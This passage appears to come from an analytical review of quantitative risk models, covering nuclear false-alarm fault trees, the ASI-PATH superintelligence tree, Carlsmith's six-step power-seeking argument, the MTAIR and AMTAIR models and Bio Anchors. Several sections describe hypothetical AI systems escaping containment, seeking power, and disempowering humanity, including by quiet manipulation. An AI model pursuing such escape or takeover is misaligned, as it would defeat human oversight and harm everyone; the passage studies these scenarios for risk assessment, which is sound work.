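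The absence of an inadvertent war rules out only the highest of these figures. If the warning systems had worked in much the same way since 1975, as the authors assumed, 37 years without such a war were enough to reject an annual probability above about 8% at the 95% level. By 2026 the same test would reject anything above about 6%. At the mean estimate of 2% a year, the chance of 51 years without a war would be 36%, so the record is compatible with that estimate and with much lower ones.

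Barrett and colleagues also compared their result with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that the risk of nuclear war from all causes was around 1% a year. The agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right, because Barrett and colleagues had borrowed Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur. His most likely figure, based on the Cuban Missile Crisis, was one crisis in 50 years. They suspected that this rate was too high for the years after the Cold War, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has weakened that objection.

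The paper used the model to compare two ways of reducing the risk. The first was to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give leaders more time to decide. The second was to keep forces at a lower alert level half the time, without letting the other side detect when.

| Policy | Median annual probability of war | Median if leaders never launch in calm periods |
|---|---|---|
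| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines does better than lowering alert levels in both columns, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the probabilities. However, the ranking covers only one kind of war. A country could use an agreement on submarines to prepare a surprise attack from close range. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where the authors worked, cautioned that someone should study the effect on deliberate war before recommending either policy.

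Reducing the number of false alarms lowered the modelled risk by less than expected, but this was an artifact of the estimation method. The formula gave each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the president when there had been fewer harmless alarms in the past.

### ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum then applied fault trees to a catastrophe with no historical record. Their 2016 model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. In the model's scenario, people build a "seed AI" that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. It then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

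At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins two events: the ASI gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it acts unsafely. Each event requires three conditions, so all six must hold for the catastrophe to happen. The model also includes decision nodes for some interventions that might prevent it.

| Event | Necessary condition | Interventions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The ASI gains a decisive advantage | Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | None |
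| | People create a seed AI | Review boards |
| | Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
| The ASI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| | Nothing deters it | None |

The next layer divides these conditions further. A seed AI could have a new design, emulate a whole human brain or take some other form, and any one of the three is enough. Whole brain emulation needs an AND gate, because researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the simulation. Review boards could stop or redirect dangerous projects of each type, much as US health officials review risky experiments on viruses, but the boards would struggle to find projects that are secret or in other countries.

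Containment can fail at two points. Limits on an AI's self-improvement may not hold, and the resulting superintelligence may have no restrictions or may escape them. Confinement restricts the AI system itself, for example by allowing it only to answer questions, while enforcement relies on other AIs to stop it from gaining power. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with an AI that improves slowly, but would be little use against one that improves too fast for anyone to intervene.

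The paper describes the gate between the two failures first as an OR gate and then as an AND gate. AND makes more sense, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent cannot escape as a superintelligence. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, containment fails 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

Barrett and Baum were less sure how to model attempts to give the AI safe goals. Some researchers wanted to prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals would stay safe, while others wanted to train the AI toward safe goals as it improved. Each approach could fail because nobody tried it, the theory was wrong, the programmers made a mistake, an adversary interfered or something else went wrong. Any of these could happen before or during the AI's self-improvement. The diagram also has a third category for other approaches, which brings the total to 30 places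 where encouraging safety research might help.

An alternative version of this part lists four precautions that developers could take before launch: goals that end up safe, goals that stay stable, openness to correction during self-improvement, and anything else. The authors did not know whether one precaution would be enough or all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each precaution has an independent 50% chance of failure, the overall chance of failure is 6% if any one is enough, since all four would have to fail, and 94% if all are necessary, since a single failure would be enough.

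Barrett and Baum left out the probabilities because they considered them too uncertain, and hoped that later researchers would supply them. Their caution was reasonable, because in 2016 nobody had the evidence to choose between widely different estimates. If each of the six conditions has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is 53%.

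Even with probabilities added, the model could not show whether an intervention was worth its cost, because it includes no costs. The probabilities of the six conditions would also be hard to estimate separately. The paper cites arguments that a seed AI created earlier would improve more slowly and so be easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to make it safe. The date of the AI's creation therefore affects two of the conditions in opposite directions, and the tree does not include that date.

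### When the argument itself may be wrong

The "AND/OR?" gates represented model uncertainty. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had written about the general problem in *Probing the Improbable* in 2008, as physicists prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth, whereas a slower one made in the collider might stay. The physicists therefore also pointed to the survival of very dense stars, which would have trapped even the fast black holes.

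Ord and his co-authors observed that a safety calculation gives the risk only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, to the total risk, which is a hundred times more than the argument's own estimate. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. Adding a second argument with the same chance of a flaw, but which could fail only for unrelated reasons, would reduce the total to about one in a billion, because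 both arguments would be flawed only one time in a million.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

The formula's own weakness is that someone still has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed proof of safety does not make a machine dangerous. A physicist who thinks the collider almost certainly harmless for other reasons might also put that risk at one in a billion, and then the possibility of a flaw would not raise the overall estimate. But the formula does show that anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion on the strength of a single argument must also defend the formula's other estimates.

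Allowing for a possible flaw in a model is most likely to raise the risk estimate when the original figure is tiny, because the true risk can't be much lower. The nuclear model's estimate of 2% a year could easily be too high or too low.

The collider has since run for years without disaster, but people would have expected that even if the risk were one in ten million, and nobody would have survived to record a disaster. Beard and colleagues note that the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for the bias this creates when they estimated the risk from particle physics experiments, but that most estimates ignore it.

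### Comparing the methods

In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel surveyed ways of estimating the risk of human extinction. Beard and colleagues, who endorsed most of the survey's recommendations, described its simplest method as one person reflecting on all the evidence and choosing a number. A more careful assessor could estimate the risk from each threat separately, or imagine many futures and judge what share of them ended in extinction.

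In another method, the assessor records only how much each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction. For example, humanity's ability to adapt to environmental change might suggest a 30% chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% chance of not surviving, leaving 60% open. The assessor then combines these partial judgments with a formula. Others can see which evidence mattered and replace the parts they dispute.

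Beard and colleagues rated a wider range of methods in 2020. Their informal ratings included the following:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
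| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Established scientific models, adapted with care | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

(The doomsday argument estimates how long humanity will last from the position of people alive today in the sequence of everyone who will ever live.)

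The methods that were easiest to use were popular but scored worst on almost everything else. The reviewers complained that researchers kept repeating poorly made estimates when better ones existed, and recommended more use of the Delphi technique and similar procedures. No method that scored well for handling uncertainty was easy for a small research group to use.

### Whose values the models contain

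In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's moral assumptions affect which risks it studies and what it recommends, an objection that better methods would not answer. They say that the field's dominant approach aims mainly to prevent the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, and they doubt that most people would agree.

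Such assumptions can matter more than the probabilities. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. If the analyst also counts the ten quadrillion future people in a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite, the expected loss is a billion lives. An agency might accept an expected loss of 800 lives for valuable research, but probably not a billion.

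In ASI-PATH, for example, Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control to a superintelligence leads to catastrophe only if the superintelligence then does great harm. People who value human self-government may reject this. For them, a catastrophe doesn't require the three conditions in the lower half of the table, and if every condition has a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8.

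Barrett and Baum stated this assumption and called it contestable, so a reader can remove it and recalculate. This is an argument for explicit models. Cremer and Kemp's own requests are that researchers acknowledge their moral and factual assumptions, and that they study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth protecting. The nuclear model meets the first request and comes close to that separation, because people with very different values can agree on whether a country has launched its missiles.

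The choice of options is harder to make neutral. Cremer and Kemp criticise Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe AI when delaying or halting AI development might also reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues likewise left out nuclear disarmament, which critics expected to cause instability, and chose two policies that seemed unlikely to do so. This may have been sensible, but their model could not show whether disarmament would have been better. Cremer and Kemp would let a wider public help decide which risks are worth taking.

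### Evidence that officials saw the work

The nuclear research had the clearest route to policymakers. Barrett's 2016 RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, presented the danger of inadvertent war to a policy audience. According to GCRI's (2020) summary, his recommendations included adjusting US forces so that they posed less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate, and avoiding new weapons that seemed designed to disable Russian command systems. The paper is evidence that Barrett tried to inform officials, but it does not show that they acted on his advice or used the 2013 probabilities.

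Cremer and Kemp provide better evidence of the field's general influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, passed researchers' advice to the UK government. These cases concern the idea of existential risk and the people who promoted it, and do not show that anyone in government consulted The Uncertain Future, the nuclear fault tree or ASI-PATH.

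## Models of the argument for AI catastrophe, 2019 to 2025

By 2019, researchers who expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe gave several reasons, and their disputes often depended on assumptions that neither side had written down. That year Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of the disputes. It showed the main hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI would pursue goals of its own and whether its abilities would improve in a sudden jump, and connected them to the dangers and research programmes based on them. The map had no probabilities, but two people who disagreed could use it to find the source of their disagreement.

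The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) set out to turn this kind of map into a quantitative model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and several members later continued with other grants. In 2021 the project published a larger map, built from the literature and comments by outside researchers.

The map begins with progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods, competition between developers, and analogies such as human evolution. These affect when and how people build "high-level machine intelligence", and whether its abilities then grow gradually or suddenly. Another module covers the possibility that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers might avoid disaster by giving the system the right goals in advance, or by building it so that they can correct it later. If they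 do neither, the map leads to two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single system or coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing power.

An arrow in this map means that information about one thing should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, facts about human evolution may change someone's estimate of how fast AI will improve, although evolution has no effect on AI laboratories. Because changing the first thing may not change the second, an analyst who wanted to use the map to predict a policy's effects would first have to work out which arrows are causal.

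The second half of the plan was to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace them with their own, and run Monte Carlo simulations. A user could then see, for instance, how the value of a safety strategy changed if hardware improved faster than expected. In 2021 this work had barely begun. The team used Analytica, a commercial program for influence diagrams. One member explained that with ordinary Bayesian network software, modellers could not leave parts of a model undefined until later, and correcting a wrong independence assumption might mean redoing much of the network.

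The working model the team released in 2023 left out most of the map. The team built it around a single six-step argument and took its expert probabilities from reviews Open Philanthropy had already commissioned.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which sets out the argument as a series of steps. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith called these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, given all the steps before it.

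| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
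| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps resemble the six conditions at the top of Barrett and Baum's fault tree, ASI-PATH, but Carlsmith supplied probabilities, which Barrett and Baum had left out.

Disagreement about the two 40% steps could raise the total the most. If Carlsmith were certain that safe systems would be much harder to build, his total would rise to about 13%. Certainty about the last step would add only a quarter of a percentage point.

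By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A modest change to two steps, raising each from 40% to 57%, would double the original figure. Nobody can check either estimate before 2070.

### The 2023 model

Users of the Analytica model set a slider for each of Carlsmith's six steps, and the program multiplies the values. One sample set of answers in the team's guide gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Users can also load the answers of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Their overall estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than three in four, and a few did not give a value for every step because they did not accept how he divided the question.

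The team reported the reviewers' median estimate as 9.15%. To show how widely expert opinion varied, it also fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers on each of the six steps, drew at random from each curve, and multiplied the draws. According to one of the resulting graphs, half of experts would put the risk below 1% and one in ten above 15%.

The graph shows a median below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with 9.15%. The higher figure is probably the product of the median answers to the six questions, while the graph shows the median of the reviewers' individual products. If so, 9.15% is not a typical reviewer's estimate, and quoting it as one would be misleading.

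The curves also show where the reviewers disagreed. Nearly all of them thought that a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but their estimates of the chance that anyone could build APS systems in time were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. This breakdown is more useful than the total because it suggests which questions are worth debating.

The team also wanted to include "outside view" arguments, which judge a prediction by comparing it with similar cases instead of following its steps. Some suggest a higher risk, such as the argument that humans displaced less intelligent species, so a more intelligent successor might displace humans. Arguments for a lower risk include that past predictions of doom have mostly failed, partly because people respond to warnings, and that futurists have a poor record when writing about distant technologies.

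Each user decides how much weight these arguments deserve. Suppose a user's six answers give 5%, the outside view suggests 1%, and the user trusts the six steps three times as much. The weighted average is then 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving the two sides equal weight, which would make it 3%. Nobody has a way to test the weights. They also limit how far a sceptic can move the answer, because with equal weights, a user who gives the same six answers but thinks the outside view implies no risk still gets 2.5%.

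In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that, after 20 years of discussion, he could find no mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. A defender of the Analytica model replied that it was one, because each step depends on the earlier ones and the technical steps can draw on technical models. For the political steps, analysts have to use war games and expert judgment, as they do when they assess whether a government will decide to build nuclear weapons. This is a fair defence of the method, but several of the six numbers will remain matters of judgment.

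### Objections to the chain

A common objection is that multiplying a long chain of conditional probabilities gives an answer that is too low. To judge Carlsmith's fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where companies have deployed dangerous systems and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People find this difficult and tend to give the probability they would have given without assuming the earlier steps. Many are also reluctant to give a probability close to 100%. If a forecaster sets each of the six probabilities 10% below its correct value, their product will be 47% too low.

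One remedy is to repeat the estimate with fewer steps. The MTAIR team suggested three: people build such systems, making them safe is hard, and a takeover follows. Carlsmith's figures then become 52%, 40% and 25%. Someone who keeps the first two figures but, when asked directly, puts the third at 50% will get a total of about 10%. If the same person also accepted all six of Carlsmith's original numbers, their answers are inconsistent and at least one needs to change, but the arithmetic cannot determine which.

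Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead argues that catastrophe will happen unless many things go right. If survival requires six things, each with an 80% chance, humanity survives only 26% of the time. The same bias that makes Carlsmith's total too low makes the risk look too high here. The framing also leaves out the possibility that humanity muddles through, as it has with some earlier dangers.

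Neither framing is neutral, and which is better depends on facts about AI. Soares's chain is closer to the truth if a single careless developer can cause a disaster, because survival then requires everyone to be careful. Carlsmith's is closer if a hostile system would have to defeat many defenders in turn. The MTAIR team thought modellers should build both and compare them, but its 2023 release contained only Carlsmith's.

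Another objection is that the six steps omit other routes to disaster, such as people misusing AI or societies breaking down under rapid change. Carlsmith claimed to estimate only the risk from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, so the objection is mainly a reason not to quote his 5% as the risk from AI as a whole.

A catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith did mean would pose a more serious problem for his model if it could skip a step. Workshop participants doubted that every takeover would pass through the fourth step, a trillion dollars in damage. A system might gain power by legal means and quiet manipulation until it was too late to stop. If such a takeover has a one in ten chance of happening in the cases where the fourth step fails, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1%. A fault tree can include this second route with an OR gate, which a plain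 chain of steps lacks.

The participants also found the third step ambiguous. Safe systems can be much harder to build than dangerous ones and still be possible, so careful developers might have safe systems to defend against dangerous ones built by reckless competitors. The later probabilities have to average over worlds with and without such defenders. Some participants wanted to split the step into two questions, one about whether anyone builds a dangerous system and another about how hard it is to build a safe one.

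The third objection is to averaging the experts' estimates. Suppose five reviewers put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 70%. Their mean is 16%, their median is 2%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 0.4%. The choice of method can change the answer by a factor of about 40, and none of the three figures shows that one reviewer considers disaster likely while another considers it practically impossible. The MTAIR team accepted much of this. It doubted that anyone could defend a decision based on one combined probability, so the model displays the whole spread and lets users look at one reviewer at a time.

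However, the model distorts the spread because, like The Uncertain Future, it treats the answers as independent. Suppose one reviewer gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each step 10%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. A program that combines their answers at random will also pair 90% with 10%, which neither reviewer believes, and the average will fall to 25%. The team acknowledged that the answers were probably correlated but did not model the correlation. If people who are pessimistic about one step are usually pessimistic about the others, the model's average is too low.

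Combining the numbers also doesn't bring people closer to agreement. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters and AI experts agreed on many predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. Many of the superforecasters seemed to distrust abstract arguments about AI risk, and no probability in Carlsmith's chain represents that distrust.

### Does more uncertainty mean less risk?

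The pseudonymous writer Froolow used the spread of estimates to argue that the risk was lower than Carlsmith thought. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow replaced each of the six probabilities with a range. Most random draws from these ranges gave a low risk, because the probabilities are multiplied together and a single low one makes the product small. The MTAIR team found the same effect in its own model, where the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% as the team widened the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers.

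Knowing less does not make people safer. It only seems to when the median is treated as the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 80% or 20%, with even odds. The product is 64% a quarter of the time, 16% half the time and 4% a quarter of the time. The median is 16%, but the chance of disaster is the average, 25%, the same as if each step had a probability of 50%.

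The general rule for two uncertain factors x and y is

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and wider ranges leave the average unchanged, as with the ranges in the 2006 bioterrorism model. In the team's model the average did fall very slightly, because the team had kept the median of each factor fixed instead of its average. With Soares's chain of things that must go right, wider ranges have the opposite effect on the median and make catastrophe look more likely.

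Froolow had borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. It works in that paper because they asked how likely it was that the number of other civilisations in the galaxy was below one, and wider ranges make very small numbers more likely. Froolow was asking how likely a catastrophe is, which depends only on the average.

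The spread still affects the value of information, because a study of the two-step example could show that the risk is 64%, 16% or 4%. Until someone does the study, a decision-maker should act on 25%.

### California's oil platforms

The team's 2023 model, as they describe it, includes no policies or costs, so nobody could use it to decide what to do about AI. As evidence that such models can resolve disputes, the team cited another Analytica model, which compared ways of retiring the 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California. By the team's account, that model led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on one plan after decades of impasse, and the state legislature then passed the plan into law almost unanimously.

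The original leases required oil companies to remove their offshore platforms completely. The main alternative was to cut each one off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015) describes a model that compared the two options. The model used numbers for cost, fish production and access to the sea, and rating scales for effects harder to measure, such as harm to marine mammals. The people involved could then say how much weight each factor deserved.

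The choice depended far more on those weights than on uncertainty about the facts. For Platform Harmony, the largest, Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* reports that the recommendation would switch to complete removal only if holding companies to their leases were given much more weight. This result was valuable because it meant that another study of removal costs would not have settled the argument.

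Henrion and colleagues found a "near-consensus" for partial removal and wrote that their results "played a role" in the decision to pass the law. This is a weaker claim than the MTAIR team's, but the dates still make it hard to confirm. Legislators introduced the bill on 19 February 2010 (California Legislature, *AB 2503*, 2010), and the Assembly passed it by 73 votes to 0 on 2 June (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 2503*, 2010). The Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study for the state, also completed the study in June.

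Hecht (2010), a lawyer who reviewed the law for a University of California environmental report card, concluded that the study "could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking process". The state had planned to use the study to start a long discussion of the options, but the legislature moved faster. Supporters of the bill did cite the findings, and legislators amended the text before passing it, so the study may have had some influence late in the process.

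The idea of partial removal also predated the model. In 2001 both houses passed a similar bill, but Governor Gray Davis vetoed it because he saw no conclusive evidence that converted platforms helped the environment. The study supplied the kind of evidence Davis had found missing, so it may have mattered more to his successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, who signed the 2010 bill, than to legislators.

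The count of 20 out of 22 is difficult to verify. Lumina's account says "almost all stakeholders" but gives no number. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed seven organisations in favour of the bill and two against, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California. This list does not refute the count, because the modellers may have consulted different organisations. But Hecht described a dispute that was still active in late 2010, with commercial fishermen and some environmental advocates opposed. The near-unanimous vote is better supported, and the student newspaper Daily Nexus reported a later Assembly tally of 68 to 2.

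The people who tell this story have an interest in it. Lumina sells Analytica, and its chief executive, Max Henrion, was the platform paper's lead author. The MTAIR team's article also recommends Analytica and mentions the commercial editions. Chevron, which supported the study, has platforms to retire and could save money by leaving parts of them in place. The project has received some outside recognition. INFORMS's *Lumina, Chevron earn DA honors* (2015) reports that it won a professional prize for decision analysis, though Henrion presented the case to the meeting.

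Lumina expected companies to start retiring platforms in 2015, but very little happened after the law passed. *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation* (Smith and Byrd, 2025) reports that operators had shown no serious interest in converting any platform to a reef. Nine platforms in federal waters had permanently stopped producing, most of them nearly ten years earlier, but their operators had not submitted a final application to retire any of them. In the Gulf of Mexico, more than 600 platforms have become reefs.

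Smith and Byrd work for an offshore consultancy and want the law changed in the industry's favour. They criticise its liability rules, its requirement that the first applicant pay to set up the programme, and its division of the savings. Some of this criticism has support outside the industry. Hecht warned in 2010 that the liability terms might cause trouble, and Coastkeeper, an environmental group, also complained about liability and unworkable timelines. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *SB 588* (2018) describes a bill that would have revised the act substantially, and operators still considered the law unworkable in 2025. In December 2023 the federal government decided in favour of complete removal, although it did not rule out reefs.

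The most awkward detail for the modellers is that the division of the savings, which helped produce agreement in 2010, later became one of the operators' reasons for not taking part. According to Lumina, the offer to share the savings with a conservation fund won over almost all stakeholders. Under the law, the state takes 55% of the savings from a project approved before 2017 and 80% after 2023, so a company's share of a $100 million saving drops from $45 million to $20 million.

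The platform model probably made the argument clearer and may have helped the bill in its final stages. The record does not show that it broke an impasse, and no reef has yet been created under the law. The comparison with AI is weaker than the MTAIR team suggested. People who disagreed about the platforms mostly accepted the same facts but wanted different things, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers nearly all agreed that a takeover would be terrible but disagreed about whether it would happen. Adjusting the weights on different goals cannot resolve a disagreement about whether something will happen.

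### Extracting models with language models

Building a model like MTAIR's by hand is slow, which is one reason the project completed so little of its plan. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, Meyer (2025) tried to use language models for this work. The resulting system, AMTAIR, converts a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network.

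AMTAIR first uses a language model to list the claims in a text and which claims affect which others. A person can check this structure before any numbers go in. A program then turns the list into questions about probabilities for the language model to answer, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI systems seek power and how likely it is if they do not. AMTAIR produced a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report in a few minutes.

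Many of those numbers are not Carlsmith's. The instructions reproduced in Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* tell the language model to estimate the probabilities, and another routine is meant to fill in any still missing. A reader of the finished network may therefore mistake the language model's guesses for Carlsmith's opinions.

The thesis gives two different accounts of the system's accuracy. *Appendix M* reports that, on clearly written arguments, the system scored about 0.75 to 0.80 for structure on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones. If a text contains 20 causal links and the system reports 20, of which 15 are right, its F1 is 0.75. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. 70% of the system's probabilities were within 0.15 of an expert's estimate. But the chapter on the system's design says that comprehensive validation "remains future work" and describes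 what tests "would likely reveal". Neither account says how many texts or probabilities Meyer tested, so the scores are best read as rough impressions.

The human standard for comparison was also thin, since it came from two people, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, who share the author's surname and worked through two papers by hand. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal links, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6, and some of their estimates differed by 30 percentage points. One careful reader might interpret the claim that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare as a 40% probability and another as 70%, and a program cannot recover a number that the writer never had in mind.

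An error of 0.15 is large when six probabilities are multiplied together. Carlsmith's total would be 0.8% if each of his figures were 0.15 lower, and 18% if each were 0.15 higher, with the last capped at 100%. The errors will not usually all be in the same direction, but a system with errors of this size could not reliably distinguish Carlsmith's estimate from that of someone far more or less worried.

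Even the thesis's simplest demonstration, a textbook network in which rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet, contains a mistake. The probabilities in its table imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time, but the table lists 45% for the sprinkler and 32% for wet grass. Meyer seems to have swapped the two. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in a network of 23 nodes than in this one, which has three.

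Meyer also used the Carlsmith network to evaluate a mandatory safety certificate for new systems. The calculation assumes that the certificate would cut the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Nearly all of that result comes from the assumption, because reducing one factor in a chain by about three quarters reduces the product by about three quarters, whatever the other factors are. The network contains no information on the hard question of whether a certificate would work that well.

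The thesis's *Discussion* chapter answers the objection that automation will miss unstated reasoning by pointing to the human checks between stages. Those checks can catch errors of structure, on which the two human readers mostly agreed, but are less help with the probabilities, on which the readers disagreed. Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude, and newer language models may well read arguments more accurately. The most practical use may be to run only the first stage, which quickly gives researchers a map of who disagrees with whom and about what, much like the one Cottier and Shah drew by hand in 2019.

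## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020 and how it fared by 2026

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about whether anyone could build powerful, goal-directed AI systems by 2070. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had already modeled a similar question in a 2020 draft report usually known as Bio Anchors. She estimated when a developer could first afford enough computation to train a transformative system, which she defined as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

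Cotra focused on computation because it seemed to be the main constraint. Researchers had proposed many of the successful designs decades before there was enough computing power for them to work well. Computation is also easier to measure than the quality of ideas or data. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, explains that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach. The date when it becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI might arrive by any route.

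### Six estimates from biology

The model measures computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so Cotra based her estimates on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. She estimated the computation that produced it in several ways and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

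| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | Median FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 10³² |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
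| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

The other 10% covered the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. The anchor also implied that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, had used enough computation to have a substantial chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average creature had the brain of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time.

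The three "horizon" anchors carried 65% of the weight. For these, the computation needed for training is

operations per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example.

The last factor, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might get none for months. If a system performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹³ examples, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP when each example lasts one second and about 10³⁵ when each lasts 12 days. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

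### When developers could afford it

Three trends then determine how quickly developers approach these requirements. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years before levelling off, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years.

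Multiplying the three trends gives the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under the assumptions for the years after 2025, effective compute grows each year by a factor of about 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or roughly 2.5.

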